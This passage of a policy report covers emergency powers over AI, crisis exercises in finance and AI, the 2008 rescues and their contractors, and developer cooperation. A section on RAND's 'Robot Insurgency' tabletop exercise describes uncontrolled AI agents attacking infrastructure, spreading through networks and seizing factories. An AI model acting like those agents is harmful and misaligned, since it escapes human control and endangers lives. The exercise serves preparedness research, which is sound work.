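Governments could abuse a law that let a minister shut down any AI system in an emergency, though such a law is the obvious response to these gaps. They have abused comparable powers before. After riots in Xinjiang in July 2009, China cut most of the region off from the internet for about ten months. The temptation to abuse power over AI could be even stronger, because a government that could switch off everyone else's models and keep its own would gain a large advantage over its opponents.

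Officials could also make honest mistakes. A bank can repay a central bank loan it didn't need, but a hospital cannot recover the hours it spent without its software. The risk of error is greatest in the emergencies this power is meant for, when officials have little time and depend on the developer for most of what they know.

That dependence also creates a risk of capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it. A developer could play down the danger from its own model and exaggerate the danger from a rival's. The auditors in the White House accord will work for the companies they audit. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before 2008, when they approved many bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid their fees.

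Experts have been sceptical of strong government measures in general. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 American specialists over three rounds. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions as the least promising options, and voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks as the most promising. But the survey was done in early 2025, before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It was also about preventing disasters, and a person can reasonably oppose mandatory audits but still want someone to have the power to stop a disaster in progress.

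The choice of safeguards on an emergency power matters more than the power's breadth on paper. Automatic expiry is one of the strongest safeguards. British emergency regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days even with approval. In the United States, the president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a law that the president may veto. The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

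EU rules protect developers in other ways. A company facing a fine can see the evidence against it, and the Commission must consider whether an outside expert has recently had contracts with the developer. These safeguards protect a company less when it faces an urgent order, because the right to 21 days to reply applies only to fines.

Public disclosure is another check. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House to publish its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A government might have to keep technical details secret, but it could publish rules on who may issue an order, what evidence they need and how long the order can last.

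Governments can also start with the capabilities that are hardest to abuse. In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came first under nearly every rule, and neither requires power over anyone's computers. But when the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed AI systems. The safest preparations to authorise may therefore do little on their own to stop the worst crises.

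## Crisis exercises and what they revealed

Governments can find some of the faults in a response plan by rehearsing it before they need it. Financial authorities have done this for more than twenty years, with mixed results. British officials learned in 2004 that they had no good way to handle an insolvent bank, and they still had none when Northern Rock ran short of cash in 2007. Rehearsals for AI emergencies began much more recently.

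### How a tabletop exercise works

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis. The organisers decide what they want to learn and write a scenario that forces a decision about it. Each participant plays a role, often their own job or their boss's. A facilitator describes the opening situation and adds new information at set times, such as a second bank running short of cash or a newspaper getting the story, so participants must decide before they know everything. Note-takers record what people decided, what they asked for and where they disagreed. The organisers then write a review, which is most useful if it assigns each problem to a named person with a deadline.

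Exercises like this are inexpensive and good at exposing confusion about who is in charge. They can't show whether a backup system will start, because nobody switches it on, or how people will behave when real money and reputations are at stake. They also miss any weakness that the scenario doesn't test. Suppose one in five of the scenarios planners might choose would expose a particular weakness. Four exercises with different, randomly chosen scenarios have about a 59 percent chance of exposing it (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 20 percent for four runs of the same scenario, however many people take part.

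### What Britain left unfixed before Northern Rock

In 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British banks, began holding joint exercises. *Northern Rock risk revealed in 2004* (Cohen and Giles, 2009), a Financial Times article, reported that one exercise that year centred on two real lenders, Northern Rock and the much larger HBOS. In its scenario, mortgage markets fell into sudden turmoil and foreign banks withdrew the money that Northern Rock's business depended on. The regulators had chosen this scenario because they were already worried about that dependence. Afterwards they concluded that they could not make the banks change, since both were profitable and it was hard to call their approach excessively risky. The FSA and the Bank later said that the exercise had aimed to find weak regulatory practices, not to predict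 which bank would fail.

The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) describes what was probably the same exercise. Its review found that officials had hardly worked out how they would deal with an insolvent bank that endangered the whole system, or who would do it. In 2005 the authorities agreed that the law allowed them only to let such a bank fail or bail it out, and that these options would not be enough in a crisis. But the economy was calm, and the Treasury put other crisis planning first. After more exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, officials decided to develop a special procedure for failing banks, and in May they agreed to write a consultation paper.

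On 14 September 2007 Northern Rock announced that it had an emergency loan from the Bank of England. Depositors withdrew £4.6 billion over the next few days, until the Treasury promised to guarantee their money. The authorities published their first discussion paper in October. According to UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), Edward Leigh, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the case, said that the Treasury's weakness had been evident since 2004 but "nothing much was done". This is slightly unfair, because the later exercises did lead to a plan for new legislation, although the plan came far too late.

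Some practical problems came to light only during the crisis. Northern Rock closed accounts by hand, so it would have needed 10 to 12 weeks to repay all its depositors and would have made mistakes in about a quarter of cases. This ruled out winding the bank down quickly. Officials in a tabletop exercise would have discovered this problem only if somebody had thought to ask the bank.

The authorities handled the failure of another mortgage bank, Bradford & Bingley, much better than Northern Rock's. The FSA declared it in default on a Saturday in September 2008, and by Monday a subsidiary of the Spanish bank Santander had bought its deposits and branches. The National Audit Office credits the experience of Northern Rock and the emergency law that Parliament had passed in February 2008. That law was a response to the run on Northern Rock five months earlier, and three years of exercises had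 not produced similar powers.

### Rehearsing failures that cross borders

A large bank's failure involves several governments, each of which may want to protect its own depositors first. Parker (2006) reported that European central banks and finance ministries had simulated the collapse of a bank with operations in several large countries. In October 2014 the heads of the American and British finance ministries and central banks, among others, met in Washington to talk through the failure of a large bank from each country. They repeated the exercise with euro-area authorities in October 2016, but said little publicly about what they had learned.

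In January 2019, 31 authorities from the eight Nordic and Baltic countries and the European Union spent two days dealing with trouble at fictional banks. They practised together because a few banks dominate the region, and the largest, Nordea, had just moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki, which changed the authorities responsible for it.

The failure of Credit Suisse in March 2023 suggests that officials under pressure may abandon a plan they have prepared. Switzerland had planned an orderly closure of the bank with American and British authorities, but arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Switzerland had not taken part in the exercises of 2014 and 2016, so the case is weak evidence of whether those were useful.

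In a 2025 drill, 38 clearing houses practised handling the default of the same imaginary member at the same time. Clearing houses stand between buyers and sellers and cover the loss if one side cannot pay. A&O Shearman's *Global CCP fire drill exercise summary report* (2026) describes the drill as the largest of its kind so far. The clearing houses could carry out their procedures simultaneously, but the news site FIN reports that they were short of experienced staff. Several needed the same specialists, such as traders who could hedge the failed member's positions. A clearing house that rehearsed alone could have counted on those traders and concluded that it was ready.

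### Cyberattacks and the shutdown of a whole sector

British authorities also rehearse operational failures, in which banks have enough money but their computers cannot move it. Such failures resemble an AI emergency more than a bank run does, because a loan would do little to fix either.

On 12 November 2013, an exercise called Waking Shark II simulated a three-day attack by a hostile state in four hours. According to WatersTechnology's *Bank of England Warns on Cyber Threat to Markets*, 14 financial firms and six infrastructure providers took part, along with regulators and government agencies. ITPro's *Bank of England to simulate cyber attacks to test threat response* reports that the organisers concluded one body should manage communications for the whole sector during an attack.

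Later exercises were more ambitious. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 22* (2022) describes a two-day simulation with 50 regulated firms. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes an exercise in which an infrastructure failure was so serious that the entire financial sector would have to shut down and restart, but it gives no findings. The latest exercise, in October 2026, dealt with disruption at a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

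That same month, a real failure at Google Cloud caused problems for customers of Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds and other banks (King, 2026, *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*). The two events were too close together for the outage to show whether the exercise had helped.

Some evidence suggests that people act on the findings of these exercises. The Bank of England (2019) said its 2018 cyber exercise showed that the sector had carried out the previous exercise's recommendations. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* gives another example. In 2022 the Bank asked firms to model the effects of corrupted data in a payment system, then revised its limit on how much payment disruption it would tolerate.

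In both cases the Bank was judging its own programme, and neither case shows that a later crisis went better. The chief of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority was much gloomier in December 2026, saying that the country was not ready for cyber and hybrid attacks after firms' plans had failed in a simulated attack on cables and satellites (YAC News' *FCA chief says Britain is unready for cyber and hybrid attacks* (2026)).

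One plausible reason for the difference from 2004 is that the Bank and the firms could make most of these changes themselves. Closing the main gap that existed before Northern Rock required new legislation, and the Treasury had given that work lower priority than other crisis planning.

### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

RAND ran the most detailed public exercise on loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, starting in spring 2025, of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Each run lasted about two hours and required no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator played the national security adviser. RAND used a different group each time, 50 people in total.

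| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and participants found that their advice depended on who it was.

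| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time. Participants therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

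All four groups also considered shutting down vulnerable machines, but they did not know which ones were most at risk or how to switch off only some of them. They doubted that the government could carry out a shutdown. Many of the machines would belong to private companies, and some would come from foreign manufacturers. Uncertainty about further attacks made participants more willing to take drastic action.

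The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to achieve.

Every group now wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area, but nobody knew which would work. All the groups wanted international cooperation that included China, and wished the two governments had already set up a private channel for this kind of emergency. They also wanted backup systems for essential services such as food, finance and health care.

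In one run, participants pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks that officials would need for this coordination. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

RAND lists three priorities that emerged from the participants' discussions: critical infrastructure that could survive such an attack, a detailed response plan written in advance, and a quick way to analyse an AI model to help find out where it came from, whether the attack was an accident and how to stop it. Most people who can do this analysis work for AI companies. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

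The scenario explains part of this pessimism, because the agents had spread worldwide before participants learned that they existed. RAND also counted only 17 of the 50 participants as current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. The results are good evidence of what well-informed people would ask for in such a crisis, but a cloud company's engineers might have known ways to stop the agents that no participant could suggest.

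RAND plans to give some future groups capabilities that the first four lacked, such as rapid attribution or a prepared response plan to criticise. If those groups make much better decisions, that would be stronger evidence about which preparations are worth funding.

Governments have also started to hold AI exercises. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry, and it ran another that September. It used the results to write a voluntary guide, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. The exercises dealt with security incidents at organisations that use AI, a much easier problem than the one RAND posed.

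### Which gaps finance and AI have in common

Some of the gaps that RAND's participants identified are familiar from finance, while others have no close equivalent there.

| Gap | Financial exercises | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Communications | No single body to handle messages for the sector; no global emergency directory | No trusted network if the agents have compromised the usual ones; no channel to China |
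| Disconnection | Unclear when to cut off an affected firm and when to reconnect it | No way to shut down only the dangerous machines |
| Specialists | Several clearing houses need the same people | Most experts work for AI companies |
| Means of response | No legal procedure for an insolvent bank | No proven way to stop the agents |
| Cause | Seldom in doubt when a bank fails | Unknown for the first week |

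AI planners may be able to learn most from banks about disconnection. When hackers break into one firm, others cut their links to it to protect themselves, and if enough do so, payments stop. After Quantum Dawn VIII, an exercise run by the American securities industry, the organisers promised to encourage firms to adopt common rules for reconnecting, according to Mondo Visione. They also planned a global directory of emergency contacts. Cloud companies, AI developers and hospitals could agree on similar rules for an AI model that might be dangerous, and this would require no new technology or legislation.

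Exercises are less useful for the last two gaps in the table. The British exercises showed officials that the law gave them too few options, but they still had to design a new procedure and get it through Parliament. By the summer of 2007 they had only agreed to write a consultation paper. Repeatedly rehearsing a loss of control might help officials decide sooner or cooperate better, but researchers would still have to work out how to trace and stop the agents.

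The shortage of specialists could also be worse than any single-incident exercise suggests, because several AI developers or banks in trouble at once might all call the same few experts, as the clearing houses did. British financial authorities have scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their responses to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

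## Small decision groups and the private firms that carry out their decisions

A few people decided how the United States would respond to the panic of 2008, chiefly Paulson at the Treasury, Bernanke at the Federal Reserve and Geithner at the New York Fed. None of them could do much alone. Paulson controlled the rescue money once Congress had approved it, and Bernanke chaired the board that voted on emergency loans. Geithner had no vote on those loans but ran the bank that made nearly all of them. All three relied on private firms to value and manage assets and, in one case, to buy a failing investment bank over a weekend.

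### The votes on Bear Stearns and AIG

Bear Stearns had about $18 billion in cash on Monday 10 March 2008 and about $2 billion by Thursday night. Its managers did not expect the firm to last through Friday. Alvarez and Dudley describe officials disagreeing about whether to lend to Bear in long calls between agencies that night and the next morning. The arguments against a loan were that Bear was the smallest of the major investment banks, that the Fed had just announced a programme that might protect the others, and that a loan might only help Bear's creditors get their money out. But if Bear failed during trading hours, lenders might pull their money from every investment bank that borrowed overnight. A loan would at least keep Bear open until the weekend, when buyers could examine it.

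The Fed's Board of Governors had to make the decision. An emergency loan needed five votes, so with all seven seats filled, two governors could have dissented without stopping it. But two seats were empty, so any one of the remaining five governors could block a loan. On 14 March one of them could not be reached, and the other four all had to agree.

The Federal Reserve (2008) announced that day that the board had "voted unanimously", but did not say that only four people had voted. The World Socialist Web Site (2008) reported the number of voters in June, after the Fed released its minutes. All five governors took part in the next meeting, on Sunday afternoon, two of them by telephone (Federal Reserve, 2008). The board had five members again in September, and all of them approved the loan to AIG. Because nobody had filled the empty seats, a rule meant to require broad agreement had made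 every decision depend on each person present.

Bernanke and Geithner also wanted the Treasury to share the risk of the Bear Stearns rescue, although the law did not require it. The Treasury thought it had no authority to cover the Fed's losses, so Paulson instead sent a letter supporting the loan and acknowledging that it might lose money.

### Nine bank chiefs at the Treasury

By 13 October the Treasury was ready to buy bank shares and wanted the most important banks to join first. Jester and colleagues explain that the Treasury left the choice to the New York Fed in order to limit political interference. The New York Fed picked nine: the four largest commercial banks, three Wall Street firms, and two custodians, which hold investments for others. Together they would receive $125 billion, from $2 billion for State Street to $25 billion each for Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo.

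The Treasury invited the nine chief executives to a confidential meeting on a public holiday, with their regulators present, and asked for an immediate answer. According to CNN's *Treasury pressed banks to take bailout* (2009), each received a one-page form with the bank's name and the amount written in by hand. Nine senior officials gave up their offices so that each chief executive could consult his board and lawyers in private, and all nine chief executives accepted.

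Paulson's talking points included a warning that if a bank did not want the capital, its regulator would "require it in any circumstance". The Treasury officials said they could not force anyone to take the money, but a regulator can order a bank to raise capital, and in October 2008 hardly any bank could have raised it from private investors. The banks heard about the Treasury's money and the regulators' threat at the same meeting.

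Officials worked hard to keep the meeting quiet. Their emails show them trying to hurry the bankers past the cameras outside. Judicial Watch, a conservative group that sued for documents about the meeting, reports that the Treasury at first said it had none. The documents came out in May 2009, seven months after the meeting.

### What a small group gains and loses

Secrecy is valuable in a panic because news that officials are discussing a bank can start a run on it. If each person who knows about a plan has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18 percent with 10 people (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 64 percent with 50. A small group can also finish faster and is more likely to give everyone the same message. On 13 October the nine banks all heard the same offer together, so none could hold out for better terms than its rivals.

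A small decision group can produce a worse plan. The Treasury's first design for the money market guarantee would have drawn large deposits out of banks, and the FDIC got it changed only after the announcement. Three weeks later, the Treasury and the Fed wanted the FDIC to guarantee new bank debt, so they had to ask it first. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, was reluctant but agreed after consulting her colleagues, on the condition that banks pay a fair price for the guarantee. A decision group can stay small and still include someone from each agency whose work the plan would disrupt.

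Secrecy also made it easier to mislead the public. Paulson had promised the nine banks, "We will state clearly that you are healthy institutions", and he did. Citigroup needed another $20 billion within six weeks. A year later, an audit by the Special Inspector General for TARP (SIGTARP), *Emergency Capital Injections Provided to Support the Viability of Bank of America* (2009), found that senior officials had serious concerns about some of the banks at the time.

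Officials could hardly have named the weak banks without starting a run. ABC News' *Government Watchdog Says Treasury and Fed Knew Bailed-Out Banks Were Not Healthy* reports that the audit found they had chosen the nine mainly for their importance to the financial system. They could have given that reason instead, without describing the banks' health. The inspector general warned that a loss of public support could make it harder for the government to respond to later crises, according to CBS News.

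The group's authority was also open to question. None of the three held elected office, and Geithner owed his post to a board of directors that commercial banks partly elected. Paulson took one easy step to widen support by contacting both presidential campaigns to brief them on the plan. The election was three weeks away, and the winner would have to run the programme.

### Checks that came after the decisions

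Congress and the courts examined these decisions, mostly long afterwards.

| Check | What it could do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Oversight Board | Review TARP as officials ran it | Met by telephone on the morning of 13 October |
| Congressional Oversight Panel | Hold hearings and publish reports, but not issue subpoenas | First report two months after TARP became law |
| SIGTARP | Conduct audits and criminal investigations | Audit of the nine-bank decision after a year |
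| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Audit the Fed's emergency lending | Report in July 2011, almost three years after the panic |
| *Starr v. United States* | Award damages to AIG's shareholders | Ended nine and a half years after the AIG loan |

The quickest of these bodies was also the least independent. Minutes from the Financial Stability Oversight Board (2008) list Bernanke as chairman and Paulson as a member, so two of the three people in the core group were overseeing their own programme.

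Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, chaired the five-member Congressional Oversight Panel. The panel asked in its first two reports, and again in letters, what the Treasury's strategy was. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for assets worth about $176 billion at the time. Six months after the law passed, the panel's *Assessing Treasury's Strategy* (2009) finally included a reply from Geithner, by then Treasury Secretary. The panel compared his approach with closing or reorganising weak banks, as governments had done in earlier crises. It adopted the report by three votes to two, and its members disagreed about whether they should propose alternatives at all.

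The inspector general had more effect on how the programme worked. SIGTARP's *Initial Report to the Congress* describes how the office got the Treasury to publish its TARP contracts and to add oversight terms to later ones. It could do this because the Treasury was still paying out the money. Oversight can therefore improve later decisions without delaying the first.

The courts never settled whether the AIG rescue was lawful. In 2011, Starr International, a shareholder controlled by AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, sued over the government's stake in AIG. The trial judge ruled for Starr in 2015, calling the stake an illegal exaction, meaning that the government had taken property without legal authority. He awarded no damages because, as Insurance Business' *Former AIG chief loses legal battle over company bailout* explains, AIG would have gone bankrupt without the rescue and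 its shareholders would have lost their investment anyway.

An appeals court set that finding aside in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG itself (Justia, *Starr International Co. v. United States*, 2017). AIG had declined to join the suit (Fox Business, *Appeals Court Vacates Ruling that Declared AIG Bailout Unlawful*). The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in March 2018 (SCOTUSblog, *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*).

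The 2015 reasoning protects officials who rescue a firm, because the firm would have been worth nothing without the rescue. It would give much less protection to an official who shut down a profitable AI service on a false alarm, because the company could point to the income it would otherwise have earned.

### Why the Fed needed JPMorgan

To rescue Bear Stearns, officials needed a buyer that was large, solvent and able to assess the firm in two days. JPMorgan Chase already dealt with Bear in the market for overnight secured loans and knew its businesses. By the end of the weekend no other firm was interested.

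On the Friday, the New York Fed lent about $13 billion to a JPMorgan subsidiary, which passed it on to Bear. On the Sunday, JPMorgan agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, a price it later raised to $10, but it insisted that the Fed take on the risk of about $30 billion of Bear's nearly $400 billion in assets. The New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane to hold those assets and lent it about $29 billion. JPMorgan lent it $1.15 billion and agreed to take the first losses, so if the assets lost $5 billion, JPMorgan would bear $1.15 billion and the Fed $3.85 billion. The Fed's loan was nonrecourse, as CFO reports, so the Fed could collect from the assets but not from JPMorgan.

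JPMorgan also guaranteed Bear Stearns's obligations until the sale closed. This was probably its most valuable contribution, because creditors had no reason to run from a firm whose debts JPMorgan would pay. Lehman failed six months later partly because nobody would give it such a guarantee.

Maiden Lane repaid its loan in full in 2012, but the terms show how much bargaining power a sole bidder has. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was also a director of the New York Fed. Reserve Bank directors did not authorise emergency loans or approve borrowers, but the GAO later concluded that such ties can create the appearance of a conflict of interest.

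### BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and the no-bid contracts

The Fed needed good security for its loans, but its staff could not value much of what Bear and AIG owned, so it hired firms that could. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) counted 103 contracts worth $659.4 million from 2008 to 2010, or less than 7 cents for every $100 of emergency lending at its peak. About three-quarters of the contract money paid for work on assistance to individual firms, whose assets were harder to value than the collateral in broad lending programmes.

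| Emergency action | Fees, 2008–2010 | Main contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Managing assets linked to Bear Stearns and AIG (the three Maiden Lane companies) | $243.3 million | BlackRock, $181.8 million |
| Loan to AIG | $212.9 million | Morgan Stanley, $108.4 million |
| Buying government-backed mortgage securities | $81.4 million | Four investment managers on equal terms |
| Loss protection for Bank of America and Citigroup | $44.2 million | |
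| Commercial paper programme | $43.4 million | PIMCO, $33.6 million |
| Loans against bundles of consumer and business debt | $29.2 million | |

AIG, Citigroup and Bank of America had to reimburse the fees for their own rescues, and programme income covered most of the rest.

The New York Fed awarded almost two-thirds of its contracts without competition, including eight of the ten largest. This was often reasonable at the start. The commercial paper programme, for example, opened 20 days after it was announced, but even the Fed's fastest competitions took about four weeks. The day after the announcement, the Fed chose the investment manager PIMCO to run the programme, and PIMCO began work three weeks before signing its final contract.

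Some no-bid contracts ran for more than two years and could have lasted ten, which urgency does not explain. A federal agency that awards a contract without competition because of an emergency must normally hold a competition within a year, but that rule does not cover the Reserve Banks. GAO recommended that they seek as much competition as practicable and limit no-bid contracts to the period of the emergency.

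PIMCO's fee shows how to pay for an unknown amount of work. The firm received $3 million a quarter plus $25 for every $1 million of commercial paper outstanding, up to $400 billion. When the programme held almost $350 billion, the fee came to nearly $12 million a quarter. If it had held only $40 billion, the fee would have been $4 million. This structure let PIMCO cover its fixed costs if few companies borrowed, without the Fed overpaying if many did.

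Conflicts of interest were harder to deal with, because they often came from the same experience that made a firm useful. BlackRock won the contracts for the AIG assets because it had already analysed them for AIG. It also managed similar securities for other clients, who could have profited from knowing what the Fed planned to sell. The Fed's contracts could require a contractor to put the team working for the Fed in a separate, locked area, monitor its emails and restrict its members' personal trading. In one case a Reserve Bank ruled BlackRock out of the work on Bank of America, which owned a large stake in the firm.

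Enforcement was patchy. In December 2008 the New York Fed asked 13 contractors to disclose their conflicts and explain how they would manage them. Only five replied in writing. One said it knew of no conflicts, but one of its affiliates began borrowing from a Fed programme that same month. The Fed's ethics officer found out two years later, from a published list of borrowers. Some on-site inspections took place more than a year into a contract. GAO found no case in which a conflict had undermined the Fed's policy goals, though such late checks could easily have missed one.

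Fed staff had conflicts of interest too. Three days after the AIG rescue, Geithner let a senior official who owned shares in AIG and General Electric keep them and continue advising on both companies. The ethics office argued that the official's work was critical, the holdings were small, and selling them with inside knowledge might break the law. Every option looked bad once the emergency had begun, so officials should have to sell such shares before they learn anything confidential.

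Morgan Stanley's roles overlapped the most. In August 2008 it advised the Treasury on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, charging only its expenses. In September the New York Fed hired it to study which parts of AIG could be sold. In October it was one of the nine banks that received public capital. Very few firms understood these assets, and nearly all of them had a financial interest in what the government did next.

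In March 2020 the New York Fed again hired BlackRock without competition, this time to manage its purchases of corporate bonds and bond funds. BlackRock ran several of the largest bond funds, and roughly half of the Fed's fund purchases went into them. The contract addressed this conflict of interest by having BlackRock charge nothing for managing the fund purchases and return the fees that its own funds earned from the Fed's money. The Fed also published the contract, so outsiders could check the terms while the programme was running. But the case for skipping competition was weaker than in 2008, because the first purchase came 50 days after the announcement. A four-week competition might have fitted into that time, although BlackRock spent part of it preparing the programme.

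### Developers hold the knowledge and the switches

In an AI emergency, officials would depend on private firms even more than they do in a financial crisis. The developer has the model's weights, the logs of what the model did and the staff who trained it. It can withdraw the model from customers or add safeguards within hours. If the model is running on rented machines, the cloud company can disconnect them. A government may have the right to inspect a model or ban its sale, but it would still need one of these firms to turn the model off.

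| What officials need | Who provided it in 2008 | Who could provide it in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| An outside judgement of the problem | BlackRock, Morgan Stanley | A few independent evaluators, such as METR; rival developers |
| Someone to take over | JPMorgan | Nobody obvious |
| Execution | Clearing banks, PIMCO | The developer and cloud companies |
| A reason to cooperate | Fees, cheap capital, a bargain price | Reputation, fear of regulation |

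Officials in 2008 could usually hire somebody other than the troubled firm. AIG, for example, did not value its own collateral for the Fed. AI has hardly any equivalent of BlackRock, meaning an outside firm with hundreds of specialists who have already studied the model. A rival developer has people with the right skills but would gain customers if the model stayed offline. METR is more independent, but the model's developer decides what METR may see and publish.

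Developers sometimes cooperate before anyone orders them to. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its ability to hack software. It gave selected organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

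Anthropic could arrange this quickly because it didn't need anyone's permission. It also chose who received the protection, much as the New York Fed chose the first nine banks, but it had no public duty to explain the choice. The head start was short, because on 9 June the company released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how cooperation can break down. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger military systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for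 the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

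The same ability would be essential in an emergency, when responders would want the developer to restrict a dangerous model at once. But a military that relies on the model has good reason to fear that the developer might restrict it for other reasons. Both concerns are reasonable, and the two sides will find it very hard to agree on who may use this ability after something has gone wrong. The dispute shows that a government can fall out badly with a company whose help it might need the next day, although it was about ordinary use and does not prove that Anthropic would refuse to help in a crisis.

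### Contracts and access rights to agree beforehand

Governments could settle several of these questions in advance, using terms that the Fed worked out under pressure.

The simplest arrangement is a call-out contract with outside specialists. It would settle hourly rates, security clearances and rules on publication in advance, so that work could start within hours. Like PIMCO's contract, it could combine a fixed fee with payment based on the amount of work. It should expire after, say, 60 days, which would leave enough time to hold a competition for any longer contract.

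These specialists would need to know the models already. BlackRock was useful on AIG's assets because it had studied them before the Fed called. Developers could give a small, vetted team regular access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones, and to logs of the models' behavior. The auditors that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could do part of this work if their contracts let them share findings with the government. More access increases the risk of theft, so the team should probably work on the developer's premises.

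Cloud companies need a different kind of agreement, one that settles which officials may ask them to isolate a customer, how the companies confirm that a request is genuine, and who pays if it turns out to be a mistake. Who pays may matter most. Suppose a company would lose $20 million by cutting off a large customer on a false alarm. If the government promises to cover 90 percent of the loss, the company risks only $2 million. The Fed made a similar bargain with JPMorgan over the Maiden Lane assets. Such a promise can make a private firm more willing to help, although money cannot stop a model from copying itself.

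Officials and contractors should also disclose their conflicts of interest every year and sell any shares that would stop them from advising on a major developer. The contracts could name a second firm for each task in case the first has a conflict or, like the clearing houses' traders, is already working for somebody else.

None of this would help much if the developer disputed the danger or was itself under suspicion, because it could delay, argue about the evidence or hand over incomplete logs. Agreements with cloud companies would then be especially valuable, since a cloud company can disconnect a model without the developer's consent, though not if the model runs in the developer's own data centre.

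## Announcements of overwhelming force and when they stop a panic

The Federal Reserve took weeks to hire firms, value assets and sign contracts in both 2008 and 2020. But in March 2020 prices jumped as soon as the Fed announced what it planned to buy, long before it spent anything. Officials may hardly need to use overwhelming force if creditors believe they have it. Bernanke and colleagues complain that in 2008 they lacked the tools to attack the panic with such force from the start.

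### Adding a guarantee to the bank run

Diamond's bank has 100 depositors with $1 each and pays $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If more than 56 people do so, waiting becomes the worse choice. Suppose the government now promises that everyone who waits will get at least $1.30, and that it will pay whatever the bank cannot. If *n* people withdraw early and the bank still has something left, the promise costs, in dollars:

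1.30 × (100 − *n*) − 2 × (100 − 1.28*n*) = 1.26*n* − 70

A negative result means that the bank can pay the $1.30 itself.

| People who withdraw early | Bank can pay each person who waits | Each receives with the guarantee | Cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 | $1.81 | nothing |
| 57 | $1.26 | $1.30 | $1.82 |
| 70 | $0.69 | $1.30 | $18.20 |
| 78 | $0.01 | $1.30 | $28.28 |
| 90 | nothing | $1.30 | $13.00 |

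Waiting now pays more than $1.28 in every row, so a patient depositor no longer has to guess what the others will do. Only the 25 who need their money withdraw, and the government pays nothing. This works because the danger comes from the depositors' own expectations, which is not true of a virus or an AI system that copies itself.

The promise also has to be large enough to stop a run. If depositors know that the government has only $10, the bank can survive 64 early withdrawals instead of 56. But if they expect 70 early withdrawals, those who wait would share $20.80 from the bank and $10 from the government. That is $1.03 each, less than they would get by withdrawing early, so they would still run, and the government could lose the whole $10. A fund of $28.28 would prevent the run, so the government would never have to spend it.

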